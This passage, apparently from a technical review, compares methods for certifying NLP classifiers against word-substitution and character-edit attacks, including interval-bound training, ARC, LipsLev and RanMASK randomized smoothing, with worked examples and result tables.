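The accuracy of Jia and colleagues' convolutional network on unaltered reviews fell from 89% with standard training to 81% with certified training. Its certified accuracy was about 7 points lower still, at 74.2%, because the bounds could not certify some reviews that the network classified correctly.

The loss of clean accuracy appears to be larger for LSTMs. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compare clean accuracy under standard training and Jia and colleagues' method on film reviews and on Yahoo! Answers questions from ten topics.

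| Texts | Network | Standard training | Certified training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Convolutional | 89.7% | 81.7% | 8.0 points |
| Film reviews | Bidirectional LSTM | 89.1% | 77.6% | 11.5 points |
| Yahoo! Answers | Convolutional | 72.6% | 63.1% | 9.5 points |
| Yahoo! Answers | Bidirectional LSTM | 74.7% | 54.3% | 20.4 points |

The LSTM's loss on ten topics suggests that a similar loss could occur in question classification with 50 fine classes, although the two datasets differ in more than the number of classes.

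Whether certified training is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews depends on how many reviews are attacked. The standard convolutional network correctly classifies 89% of ordinary reviews and 7.9% of those altered by the genetic attack, compared with 81% and 75.0% for the certified network. The certified network is therefore more accurate overall when more than about 11% of reviews are attacked this way. Below that share, it makes more errors than the standard network but still provides the guarantee.

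The certified convolutional network reached only 86% accuracy on its own training reviews, less than the standard network achieved on unseen ones, so the drop in clean accuracy is not due to overfitting (memorizing the training texts). Making the certified network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might.

The boxes themselves can force errors. Suppose "country" may be replaced by "nation", whose vector is (0.9, 0.8). The box around these two words spans 0.9 to 1.3 and 0.4 to 0.8, so it overlaps the box around "city", "town" and "village". No classifier can give the points in the overlap both labels, so at most one of the two lists can be certified over its whole box. None of the five words lies in the overlap, however, and the score $1.55 - x^{(1)} - x^{(2)}$ classifies all of them correctly. Adding the sum of the two numbers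 as a coordinate separates the boxes, because the sum is at most 1.4 for the first list and 1.7 for both words on the second. A learned transformation can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

Certified training also takes longer than standard training. Jia and colleagues report that each pass through the data takes two to four times as long. Bouri and Saoud measured almost five minutes per pass for a bidirectional LSTM on the film reviews and five seconds for a convolutional network.

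### Certified training against a complete check

Huang and colleagues also tested networks with certified training on every allowed version of each text. The networks had one convolutional layer and were trained on film-review sentences from SST and on AG News. For SST, one task allowed up to three typing errors per sentence, and another allowed up to three words to be replaced with synonyms. For AG News, they checked every version with up to two typing errors.

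Their training loss also mixes the ordinary loss with the worst-case bound, but their $\kappa$ is the weight of the ordinary loss, not of the bound as in Jia and colleagues' notation. The weight of the bound rises from 0 to 0.75 during training. The table compares this with standard training and with adversarial training, which adds the most damaging text that HotFlip finds at each step.

| Task | Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Every version correct |
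|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typing errors | Standard | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms | Standard | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | Certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, typing errors | Standard | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
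| | Certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On SST with typing errors, adversarial training scores 1.8 points higher than certified training under the HotFlip attack, but 47.3 points lower when every allowed misspelling of each input is checked. Judging by the attack alone would therefore lead to the wrong choice. After certified training, the attack and the complete check give the same accuracy on both typing-error tasks.

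With synonyms, the choice is much closer. Certified training raises robust accuracy by 1.9 points over adversarial training but lowers clean accuracy by 3.3. The largest perturbation set in this task has only 5,136 sentences, few enough to certify robustness by checking them all. For short questions with short word lists, adversarial training followed by enumeration may therefore be the better option.

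Larger perturbation sets call for bounds instead, since a single AG News text can have 260,282 versions with up to two typing errors. Huang and colleagues found that the network with certified training had a certified accuracy on AG News very close to the result of the complete check. Networks with the other kinds of training generally had loose intervals, and their certified accuracy could be far below their true robustness. A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence of fragility unless the network was trained for the same kind of bound.

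### Training inside the convex hull

To search the convex hull for damaging mixtures of words, Dong and colleagues describe each mixture by unrestricted numbers $\hat{w}_v$, one per listed word, and convert these to weights with softmax:

$$ \lambda_v = \frac{e^{\hat{w}_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\hat{w}_{v'}}}. $$

The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so every gradient step stays inside the hull. The classifier then trains to give similar class probabilities for the original text and for the mixture. Gradients also update the vectors of all the words in the mixture, which moves words on the same list to positions that the classifier treats alike.

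On film reviews, their LSTM kept 79.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 64.7% for Jia and colleagues' LSTM. Under PWWS, the attack based on WordNet, the figures were 77.1% and 59.6%. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, training in the hull lowered a bidirectional LSTM's clean accuracy by 4.8 points, to 84.3%, instead of by 11.5 points.

But training in the hull gives no certificate, because the search can miss the worst mixture. The LSTM trained in the hull may well be more robust than Jia and colleagues' LSTM, but its 79.0% accuracy under attack does not prove it.

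Much of the method's resistance to attack seems to come from the word vectors. When Dong and colleagues initialized an LSTM with their trained vectors and otherwise trained it in the standard way, its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an undefended model.

### Word vectors trained for narrow boxes

Better word vectors can also raise certified accuracy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the vectors with a loss of their own. For a word $w$ with listed synonyms $S(w)$, its first part is

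$$ d(w) = \Big\| \max_{v \in S(w)} |e(w) - e(v)| \Big\|_1, $$

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. For "city", the largest differences are 0.3 in the first coordinate and 0.6 in the second, so $d$ is 0.9. Reducing $d$ narrows the box around the list.

Shrinking every vector towards zero would also reduce $d$, but it would make the words harder to tell apart. The second part of the loss therefore rewards distance from randomly chosen words that are not synonyms, up to a fixed limit $\alpha$. It also counteracts long chains of near-synonyms, which could pull "good" and "bad" together.

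Wang and colleagues tested convolutional networks with the same interval bounds as before, so these are certified accuracies:

| Training | IMDB | Yelp reviews | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training alone | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| New word vectors, standard training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| New word vectors, certified training | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The middle row is remarkable because Wang and colleagues trained the classifier without the worst-case loss. But they trained it for only one pass through the data, because certified accuracy declined with further standard training. Narrow boxes at the input help only if the later layers don't widen them again.

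The bottom row also implies a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same texts, so this network must classify at least 84.78% of the unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 81% for Jia and colleagues' certified convolutional network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. Wang and colleagues also list the certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' convolutional network as 67.83%, well below the 74.2% in the original paper. The safest measure of progress is therefore the 8-point gain over Wang and colleagues' own run without the new vectors.

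### The best certified figures for LSTMs

New word vectors may also help LSTMs, since narrower boxes narrow the gates' intervals, but results for convolutional networks do not show how much.

Two recent papers on LSTMs report higher numbers as certified robustness, but both numbers are accuracies under one particular attack, not certified accuracies. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% on film reviews, and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reaches 92.4% with a bidirectional LSTM. Jia and colleagues' 63.0% from 2019 therefore remains the highest certified accuracy reviewed here for an LSTM on IMDB when every listed word may change at once, although the wider literature may contain a higher one.

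## Certifying a limited number of edits, including insertions and deletions

Boxes at every position allow all the words to change at once, even when the adversary may change only a few. An edit budget is the maximum number of words or characters the adversary may change. A certificate for a small budget has to cover far fewer texts, so it can hold when one that allows every word to change fails.

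Suppose a question has three replaceable words and a margin of 0.6, and each word affects the margin independently of the others. The worst allowed replacement lowers the margin by 0.4 at the first position, 0.1 at the second and 0.3 at the third. Making all three replacements lowers it by 0.8, to −0.2, so a box at every position gives no certificate. The two most damaging replacements lower it by 0.7, which is also enough to change the prediction. A single replacement lowers it by at most 0.4, leaving at least 0.2, so the prediction is certified against any single replacement.

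### Counting edits in a linear bound

Xu and colleagues apply an edit budget to their linear bounds by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Let $d_i$ be the worst drop at position $i$. Let $g_{i,j}$ be the lowest margin when the adversary has changed exactly $j$ of the first $i$ words and none of the later ones. Then

$$ g_{i,j} = \min\big(g_{i-1,j},\; g_{i-1,j-1} - d_i\big). $$

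The first option keeps word $i$ and the second replaces it. For the three-word example, this gives:

| Positions considered | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | | | |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | | |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The bound for a budget of $\delta$ is the lowest of the last-row entries that use at most $\delta$ edits. For a linear function, sorting the drops and subtracting the $\delta$ largest gives the same answer. Dynamic programming is needed when the effect of a change depends on the surrounding words.

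Xu and colleagues' hybrid method uses the budget only in this last step and computes the ranges needed for the planes with intervals. On film-review sentences, an LSTM trained with intervals for one replacement had a certified accuracy of 78.2% at every budget from one to six, as expected if the intervals ignore the budget. With the hybrid method in both training and certification, certified accuracy was 79.0% for one replacement and 78.6% for six. The budget mattered much more for a transformer with standard training, where tighter linear bounds certified 65.0% of the sentences for one replacement and 38.7% for six.

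Counterexamples set an upper limit on the number of word replacements that can be certified. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) describes a search for counterexamples with as few replacements as possible.

### One region for each position and number of edits

In an LSTM, replacing a word changes the state carried to every later word, so the drop from a replacement at a given position is not fixed. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2021) introduces ARC ("Abstract Recursive Certification"), which instead counts the edits as the LSTM reads the text.

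For replacements alone, ARC stores a region $R_{k,j}$ for each position $k$ and number of edits $j$. The region is a box that contains every hidden and cell state that the LSTM can have after $k$ words, $j$ of them replaced. It follows from two earlier regions:

$$ R_{k,j} = \text{LSTM}(x_k,\, R_{k-1,j}) \;\sqcup\; \text{LSTM}(B_k,\, R_{k-1,j-1}). $$

Here $B_k$ is the box around the allowed replacements for word $k$, excluding the original word. The function LSTM computes one LSTM step with interval rules, and $\sqcup$ merges two boxes into the smallest box containing both.

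In "Which city lies on the Danube?", suppose that "what" can replace "which", and "town" or "village" can replace "city". After two words, the region for one edit contains the states for "What city", "Which town" and "Which village". The state for "What town" belongs to the region for two edits, which isn't needed when the budget is one edit. For a ten-word question with eight alternatives per word and a budget of two edits, certification involves computing about 30 regions instead of checking 2,961 texts.

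The method loses precision when it merges states. Suppose the state has two entries, both 0 for the original text, and the margin is 1.5 minus their sum. Changing the first word sets the first entry to 1, and changing the second word sets the second to 1. Either change alone leaves a margin of 0.5. But a box that contains the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5. That state requires both edits, so the box includes a case that the one-edit budget excludes.

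Counting edits works better when the edits affect the same entry. If each of the two changes adds 1 to the first entry, the region for one edit stops at 1, whereas a method that doesn't count edits would have to allow 2. In general, each of ARC's regions lies inside the region that the same interval rules would give if every word could change, so counting never loosens the bounds.

After processing the last word, ARC merges the regions for all permitted edit counts before it bounds the class scores. Bounding the margin on each final region separately would give a bound at least as tight and would need only a few extra evaluations of the output layer.

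Zhang and colleagues call Xu and colleagues' dynamic programming a special case of ARC. Both methods use the same recursion, but Xu and colleagues store one number per pair, computed from a finished linear bound, while ARC stores a region of states. In the example with two entries, the linear bound would certify a budget of one, but ARC would not. ARC does better when a small budget keeps the gates' ranges narrow.

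### Deleting and repeating words

A method with one box per position works only if the text keeps its length. An LSTM's state has the same size after any number of words, so ARC can also merge the states of longer and shorter texts.

The user describes the allowed edits in a small language from the same researchers' earlier paper, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. Each transformation has a match function, which selects strings of $s$ words, and a replace function, which lists the strings of $t$ words that may take their place. It also has its own budget. Most of the experiments use these three:

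| Transformation | $s$ | $t$ | What ARC computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a stop word such as "the" or "of" | 1 | 0 | Carries the region over without an LSTM step |
| Repeat a word | 1 | 2 | Runs two LSTM steps on the same word |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 1 | 1 | Runs one step on the box around the synonyms |

Rules in this language can also change phrases. One set of rules for film reviews replaces "this movie" with "the film" and deletes "one of" from "one of the most". A rule with $s = 1$ and $t = 2$ could insert a new word from a list, but the three transformations above insert only copies of words already in the text.

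Each edit applies to a separate part of the original text, so the perturbation set can include a text with a duplicated word, but not one where a synonym has also replaced one of the copies. In question classification, the stop-word list should not include "who" or "what", because deleting either word may remove the only sign of the question's class.

When several transformations are allowed, each region has a separate count for each one. Allowing up to two repetitions and two replacements gives nine combinations of counts. A ten-word question with eight synonyms per word then needs at most 99 regions, whereas the perturbation set contains about 110,000 texts. All texts in a region have the same length, because the position and the counts determine how many words the LSTM has read.

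For a bidirectional LSTM, ARC repeats the calculation on the reversed text with reversed transformations.

### What ARC certifies

Zhang and colleagues train the LSTM as Jia and colleagues do, but use ARC's final region to bound the worst loss. This trains the network to keep the merged boxes small for the chosen edits.

The table compares their training with adversarial training against HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, when the adversary may make up to two edits of each kind. The film-review sentences are short enough to check every version these edits allow.

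| Allowed edits | Training | Clean | Certified | Every version correct | Under HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, synonyms | HotFlip | 84.0% | 4.3% | 74.6% | 78.7% |
| | ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Repetitions, synonyms | HotFlip | 82.5% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 75.9% |
| | ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Deletions, repetitions | HotFlip | 84.4% | 0.0% | 68.7% | 80.6% |
| | ARC | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% | 78.6% |

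HotFlip training gives higher accuracy under attack than ARC's training in all three cases, but lower robust accuracy. In one attack that used repetitions, a network with standard training classified "this is pretty dicey material" as negative, but switched to positive when the adversary replaced "is" with "becomes" and repeated "pretty" and the full stop.

Certified accuracy is 4.5 points below robust accuracy for deletions with synonyms and 8.6 points below for repetitions with synonyms. Repetitions are probably harder to bound because any word can be repeated, while only stop words can be deleted.

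The gap was larger in an experiment with five sentiment classes and a Tree-LSTM, which combines words along a sentence's grammatical structure. When words could be repeated or replaced with synonyms, the network correctly classified every version of 37.6% of the sentences, but ARC certified only 17.1%. Question classification has six or 50 classes, so the two-class results may be too optimistic for it.

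Zhang and colleagues compared bidirectional LSTMs on full IMDB reviews for budgets of one and two synonym replacements. They trained a separate ARC network for each budget.

| Training | Budget | Clean | Certified | Every version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 1 | 76.8% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Dong and colleagues | 1 | 82.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% |
| ARC | 1 | 87.7% | 77.8% | 82.6% |
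| Jia and colleagues | 2 | 76.8% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | 2 | 82.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| ARC | 2 | 86.3% | 71.0% | 78.2% |

Training for a small budget lowers clean accuracy much less than training for changes at every position. The complete check also shows that Dong and colleagues' training inside the convex hull makes a network robust at these budgets, although ARC can't certify this robustness. For two replacements, their network is the most robust of the three.

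### Budgets above two

Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe ARC as able to handle "a small number of input perturbations". On short sentences, ARC was still effective with more than two substitutions. With three synonym replacements, it certified 73.3% of the film-review sentences, and the LSTM classified every version correctly for 77.9% of them.

Zhang and colleagues also took the LSTM that they had trained for two repetitions and two synonym replacements and raised both budgets at test time:

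| Budget for each kind of edit | Certified | Every version correct | Under HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 61.9% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 45.0% | not computed | 67.9% |
| 5 | 41.7% | not computed | 67.6% |

At a budget of five, a text can have up to ten edits, and the largest perturbation set has about $10^{10}$ members. ARC still certifies 41.7% of the sentences, so certification does not fail suddenly after two edits. But the bounds do get looser. When the limit rises from one edit of each kind to three, robust accuracy falls by 5.4 points and certified accuracy by 14.2. For long reviews, the published tests stop at two replacements, so the claim is untested there.

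How many sentences ARC can certify depends more on how the model was trained than on how many edits are allowed. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with POPQORN on 100 sentences, allowing up to three word replacements. For POPQORN, they enclosed each word's synonyms in a ball. On an LSTM trained for ARC, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, although POPQORN crashed on 45% of the examples. On an LSTM with standard training, ARC certified only 5% and POPQORN 28%. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN almost 13 minutes.

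### A maximum effect for each character edit

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one into the other. "What" and "who" are at distance 2, because turning "what" into "who" requires replacing the "a" with an "o" and deleting the "t". A classifier that correctly assigns different classes to "What sank the Titanic?" and "Who sank the Titanic?" therefore cannot be certified against two character edits on either question.

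ARC's language covers single characters as well as words, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues take a different approach, called LipsLev. They limit how far one edit can move the margin. A Lipschitz constant normally refers to distances between vectors, which, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes, does not carry over directly to text. LipsLev therefore looks for a constant $G$ with

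$$ |M(x) - M(x')| \le G \cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(x, x') \quad \text{for all texts } x'. $$

If the margin on the original text is $M(x)$, the prediction is safe for any number of edits below $M(x)/G$. With a margin of 1.0 and $G = 0.4$, it is safe for up to two edits.

This bound assumes that every edit causes the largest drop that any edit could cause. In the three-word example, the drops were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If the margin were 0.75, the exact calculation would certify two changes, because their drops total at most 0.7. Assuming a drop of 0.4 per change would certify only one, because two would total 0.8.

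LipsLev needs a particular architecture. The network looks up a vector for each character, applies one or more convolutional layers with ReLU, adds up the resulting vectors over all positions and computes the class scores from the sum. For the true class $y$ and a rival $j$, the constant is

$$ G = \|w_y - w_j\|_r \cdot M(K^{(1)}) \cdots M(K^{(l)}) \cdot M(E), \qquad \frac1p + \frac1r = 1. $$

The factor $M(E)$ limits how much one edit can change the input. It is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. A convolutional filter of width $q$ consists of $q$ matrices. Each character enters $q$ windows, once through each matrix, so $M(K)$ is the sum of the matrices' norms. ReLU cannot enlarge a difference between its inputs. The last factor comes from applying Hölder's inequality to the weights $w_y$ and $w_j$ of the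 two classes.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance to compare intermediate sequences of different lengths. A pairing matches vectors from the two sequences in order and may leave some unpaired. Its total is the sum of the distances between paired vectors and the lengths of the unpaired vectors. The ERP distance is the smallest total over all such pairings.

### An insertion that exceeds the bound

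The formula for $G$ is sound for replacements but fails for some insertions. One counterexample is a small network with a single filter of width ten. The character "a" has the value 1, "b" has the value 0, and the text is "ab" repeated ten times. The filter takes each character's value, subtracts the value of the character eight places later, and applies ReLU to the result.

Characters eight places apart are equal and contribute nothing, so the outputs add up to 4, all from the last eight characters, which have no partner. After one "b" is inserted after the tenth character, the filter compares the third character, an "a", with the inserted "b", and the fifth, seventh and ninth characters, also "a"s, with "b"s that were previously seven places away. These four pairs contribute 1 each, which raises the total by 4, to 8. But the formula gives $M(E) = 1$ and $M(K) = 2$, so with a final weight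 of 1 it allows a change of at most 2.

An insertion shifts all later characters, so every window that spans the insertion contains a different combination of characters. These differences can add up to more than the effect of the inserted character alone.

This can produce a false certificate. Suppose a second filter counts the "a"s, of which both texts have ten, and the margin is 0.78 times this count minus the first filter's total. The margin is then 3.8 on the original text. With $p = \infty$, the formula gives $G = 1.78 \times 2 = 3.56$, which is less than the margin, so it certifies one edit. But the insertion lowers the margin to −0.2, which changes the prediction.

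For a network with one convolutional layer, multiplying $G$ by the filter width makes the bound valid for insertions and deletions, but it certifies far fewer texts. On 1,000 texts from the Fake-News dataset, with filters of width ten and $p = 1$, LipsLev reports 88.9% certified accuracy for one edit and 4.3% for ten. With $G$ ten times as large, only the 4.3% would remain certified for one edit of any kind. A tighter correction may exist, and the original figures remain valid for replacements.

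### Character certificates in practice

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with one convolutional layer and compared LipsLev with a complete check and with intervals adapted to insertions and deletions. For each dataset, the table shows the norm that gave LipsLev its best result for one edit. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts.

| Dataset | Clean | One edit: every version correct | One edit: intervals | One edit: LipsLev | Two edits: LipsLev | Two edits: under attack |
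|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| SST | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |

For one edit, LipsLev never certifies a larger share of texts than the complete check confirms, so these totals are no evidence that the flaw affected the trained networks. It could still have affected the results for individual texts.

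For one edit, the complete check is also better when time allows. It took about 29 seconds per AG News text and gave the exact answer, while the intervals took slightly longer and certified less than half as many texts. LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. Its speed matters more for two edits, because the number of versions to check for an SST sentence can grow from 33,742 at distance 1 to hundreds of millions at distance 2.

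Keeping $G$ small during training lowers accuracy. With standard training on SST, the networks classified 86% to 89% of the validation sentences correctly, but $G$ was between 129 and 2,850, and LipsLev certified none of the sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its own constant, which keeps $G$ at or below 1. Clean accuracy then fell to between 63% and 67%. Adding more layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

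They also tried a penalty on $G$ instead. The strongest penalty produced a network with 56.2% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy, far above the 18.7% in the table, but this network gave nearly the same answer to every sentence. A classifier that always gives the same answer is certifiably robust to any edit, so certified accuracy on two classes means little unless it exceeds the share of the more common class.

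Longer texts were easier to certify. On SST, the sentences that LipsLev certified for one edit averaged 127 characters, compared with 98 for the rest. The complete check showed the same trend, so loose bounds are not the only reason. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that changing one character affects the meaning of a long text less. TREC questions are short, so they are among the harder texts to certify.

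The formula for $G$ does not apply to LSTMs or transformers. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead obtains edit-distance certificates from random deletions, for a smoothed classifier.

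## Certifying by voting over randomly altered texts

A smoothed classifier generates many randomly altered copies of a text, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each, and returns the class with the most votes. If two texts differ in only a few words, many of their random copies are identical, so the two votes can't differ by much. This argument works for any base classifier and doesn't require bounds on its gates or layers.

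The main reason to certify by voting is that interval bounds work poorly on deep networks. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, point out that these bounds can loosen exponentially with the number of layers, which makes them a poor fit for transformers. Zeng and colleagues also say interval certification is hard to scale to networks such as BERT.

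### The vote and its lower bound

RanMASK, the method of Zeng and colleagues, hides random words behind a placeholder. Suppose a text $x$ has $h$ words, of which $k$ stay visible. Let $H$ be a random choice of $k$ positions, with every choice equally likely, and let $x_H$ be the copy that shows only those words. The vote share of class $c$ is the probability that the base classifier $f$ outputs $c$:

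$$ p_c(x) = \Pr_H\big[f(x_H) = c\big]. $$

The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts for the largest share of the copies. The base classifier has to learn from texts with hidden words, or it would misclassify too many of these copies. Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa, which was originally trained to guess hidden words.

The exact share takes one run of the base classifier for every possible choice of visible words. With 20 words and two visible, there are only 190 choices, so running all of them is cheaper than sampling and gives an exact answer. With 43 words and four visible, there are 123,410. Zeng and colleagues therefore sample 5,000 copies and compute a lower confidence bound on the winning share. If $n_c$ of $n$ copies vote for class $c$, the Clopper-Pearson bound is

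$$ \underline{p}_c = B(\alpha;\, n_c,\, n - n_c + 1), $$

where $B$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the beta distribution with the two parameters after the semicolon. The true share is at or above this bound with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and 5,000 copies, 3,500 votes (70%) give a bound of about 0.689, and a unanimous vote gives 0.9994.

### How many changed words the vote survives

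Suppose an adversary replaces $d$ words of $x$ and obtains $x'$. Choose the same visible positions in both texts. If all $d$ changed words are out of sight, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. The votes can differ only if at least one changed word is visible, which has the probability

$$ \Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}. $$

The winning share can therefore fall by at most $\Delta$. If $\underline{p}_c - \Delta > 0.5$, class $c$ keeps a majority on every text with up to $d$ replaced words, whatever the new words are. For a 20-word text with two words visible, the requirements are as follows.

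| Replaced words | Chance that at least one is visible | Winning share must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.868 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.947 |
| 6 | 0.521 | impossible |

Hiding more words lowers $\Delta$ but leaves the base classifier fewer words to use. If half or more of the words stay visible, each word appears in at least half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't certify robustness to one replaced word.

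The condition also means that more than half of all votes must come from copies without the replaced word. Certifying "Which city lies on the Danube?" against any one replacement would require the base classifier to recognize a question about a city mostly from copies without the word "city".

### An estimate in place of a bound

Zeng and colleagues use a weaker condition. Class $c$ can lose a vote only on a copy that shows a changed word and was originally classified as $c$. They therefore replace $\Delta$ with $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the share of votes for $c$ among the copies that show at least one changed position. Their proof of this condition is correct, but $\beta$ depends on which words the adversary changes.

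In their experiments, they set $\beta$ equal to the estimated overall vote share. To support this, they chose the changed positions at random and found that the two quantities were nearly equal on average. But an adversary can pick the positions where $\beta$ is highest.

In the example with 20 words, the estimate lowers the required share from 0.600 to 0.556 for one replacement and from 0.695 to 0.621 for two. Suppose the winning share is 0.56 and every copy that shows the word "city" votes for the winning class. The weaker condition holds, because 0.56 − 0.56 × 0.10 = 0.504. But if the adversary replaces "city" and all those copies change their vote, the share drops to 0.46, and with two classes the prediction changes despite the certificate.

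For one replaced word, a valid refinement is to bound, for each position, how often class $c$ wins while that position is hidden, provided that the confidence bounds hold for all positions together. For several words, the number of combinations of positions grows quickly, and setting $\beta = 1$ is the simplest safe choice.

### What RanMASK certified

Zeng and colleagues tested 1,000 texts each from AG News and SST. The table gives the clean accuracy and the median number of certified word replacements they report. A misclassified text counts as less than zero, so a median of five means at least half of all the texts are correctly classified and certified against any five replacements.

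| Words hidden | AG News: clean | AG News: median | SST: clean | SST: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

The main results are thus five words on AG News and two on SST. Sentiment often depends on one or two words. If "love" is the only positive word in a sentence and most copies hide it, most votes are based on text that doesn't show the sentiment. News items contain more words that point to the topic, so some usually stay visible.

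The medians appear to be one too high, because Zeng and colleagues' procedure raises $d$ until the condition fails, then returns the value at which it failed. In the top row, 40% of the words are hidden, so a replaced word is visible in about 60% of the copies. No vote can then satisfy the condition even for one replaced word, yet the reported median is 1.

A later replication fits this explanation. *CERT-ED*, by a group at the University of Melbourne, reports medians of 2, 4 and 4 for RanMASK on AG News with 80%, 90% and 95% of the words hidden, while Zeng and colleagues report 3, 5 and 5. Four words on AG News and one on SST are therefore safer figures, and replacing the estimate for $\beta$ with a strict bound could lower them further. For example, certifying four replacements in a 43-word text with four visible words requires a winning share of 0.834 under the strict condition but only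 0.750 with the estimate.

### Other ways to randomize a text

The type of random change determines which edits the overlap argument can cover. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) and WordDP (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) randomize the choice of synonyms. Text-CRS (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each kind of edit. CISS (Zhao and colleagues) adds noise to an internal representation of the text, and CERT-ED deletes random words.

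| Method | What varies at random | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER, WordDP | Synonym at each position | Replacements from known lists |
| RanMASK | Which words are visible | Any replacement of up to $d$ words |
| CISS | Numbers in the text's representation | Replacements from known lists, at every position |
| Text-CRS | Word vectors and word order | Replacement, reordering, insertion or deletion within stated distances |
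| CERT-ED | Which words remain | Any $r$ replacements, insertions and deletions |

When the sampler draws synonyms, the overlap argument depends on how many words the synonym lists share. Suppose the sampler replaces "city" with "city", "town" or "village", and "town" with "town", "city" or "district", each with equal probability. The two lists share two of their three words, so the random copies of the original and the altered text can match in two cases out of three. Replacing "city" with "town" can lower a vote share by at most 1/3. Two such replacements can lower it by up to $1 - (2/3)^2 = 0.56$, which is too much for any certificate. If the lists were identical, the replacement would not affect the vote.

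WordDP builds on differential privacy, which limits the factor by which a small change to the input can alter the probability of any output. If that factor is at most $q$, the winning label stays ahead as long as its share of the vote is more than $q^2$ times the runner-up's. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, $q$ must be below 2.

SAFER and WordDP both require knowledge of the adversary's synonyms. Zhang and colleagues also object that both methods treat all synonyms on a list as equally likely, which they consider unrealistic and a cause of low certified accuracy. Text-CRS instead makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones.

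**Noise in the representation.** CISS combines interval bounds with voting. A shallow encoder $s$ turns the text into a vector, and interval propagation gives a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $u_i$ for each of its numbers over all combinations of listed words. The encoded text can then move by at most

$$ \hat{R} = \sqrt{\sum_i \max\big(u_i - s_i(x),\; s_i(x) - l_i\big)^2}. $$

A deep classifier votes on copies of this vector with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winner's share is $p_A$ and the runner-up's is $p_B$, the vote is stable within a radius of

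$$ R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big), $$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The certificate holds if $\hat{R} \le R$.

For example, if the encoding has two numbers that can move by 0.3 and 0.4, $\hat{R}$ is 0.5. With $\sigma = 0.5$, vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give $R = 0.64$, which is enough to certify the text, while 0.8 and 0.2 give only 0.42. Training penalizes any text whose $R$ does not exceed $\hat{R}$ by a set margin, so the encoder learns to keep listed synonyms close together relative to the noise.

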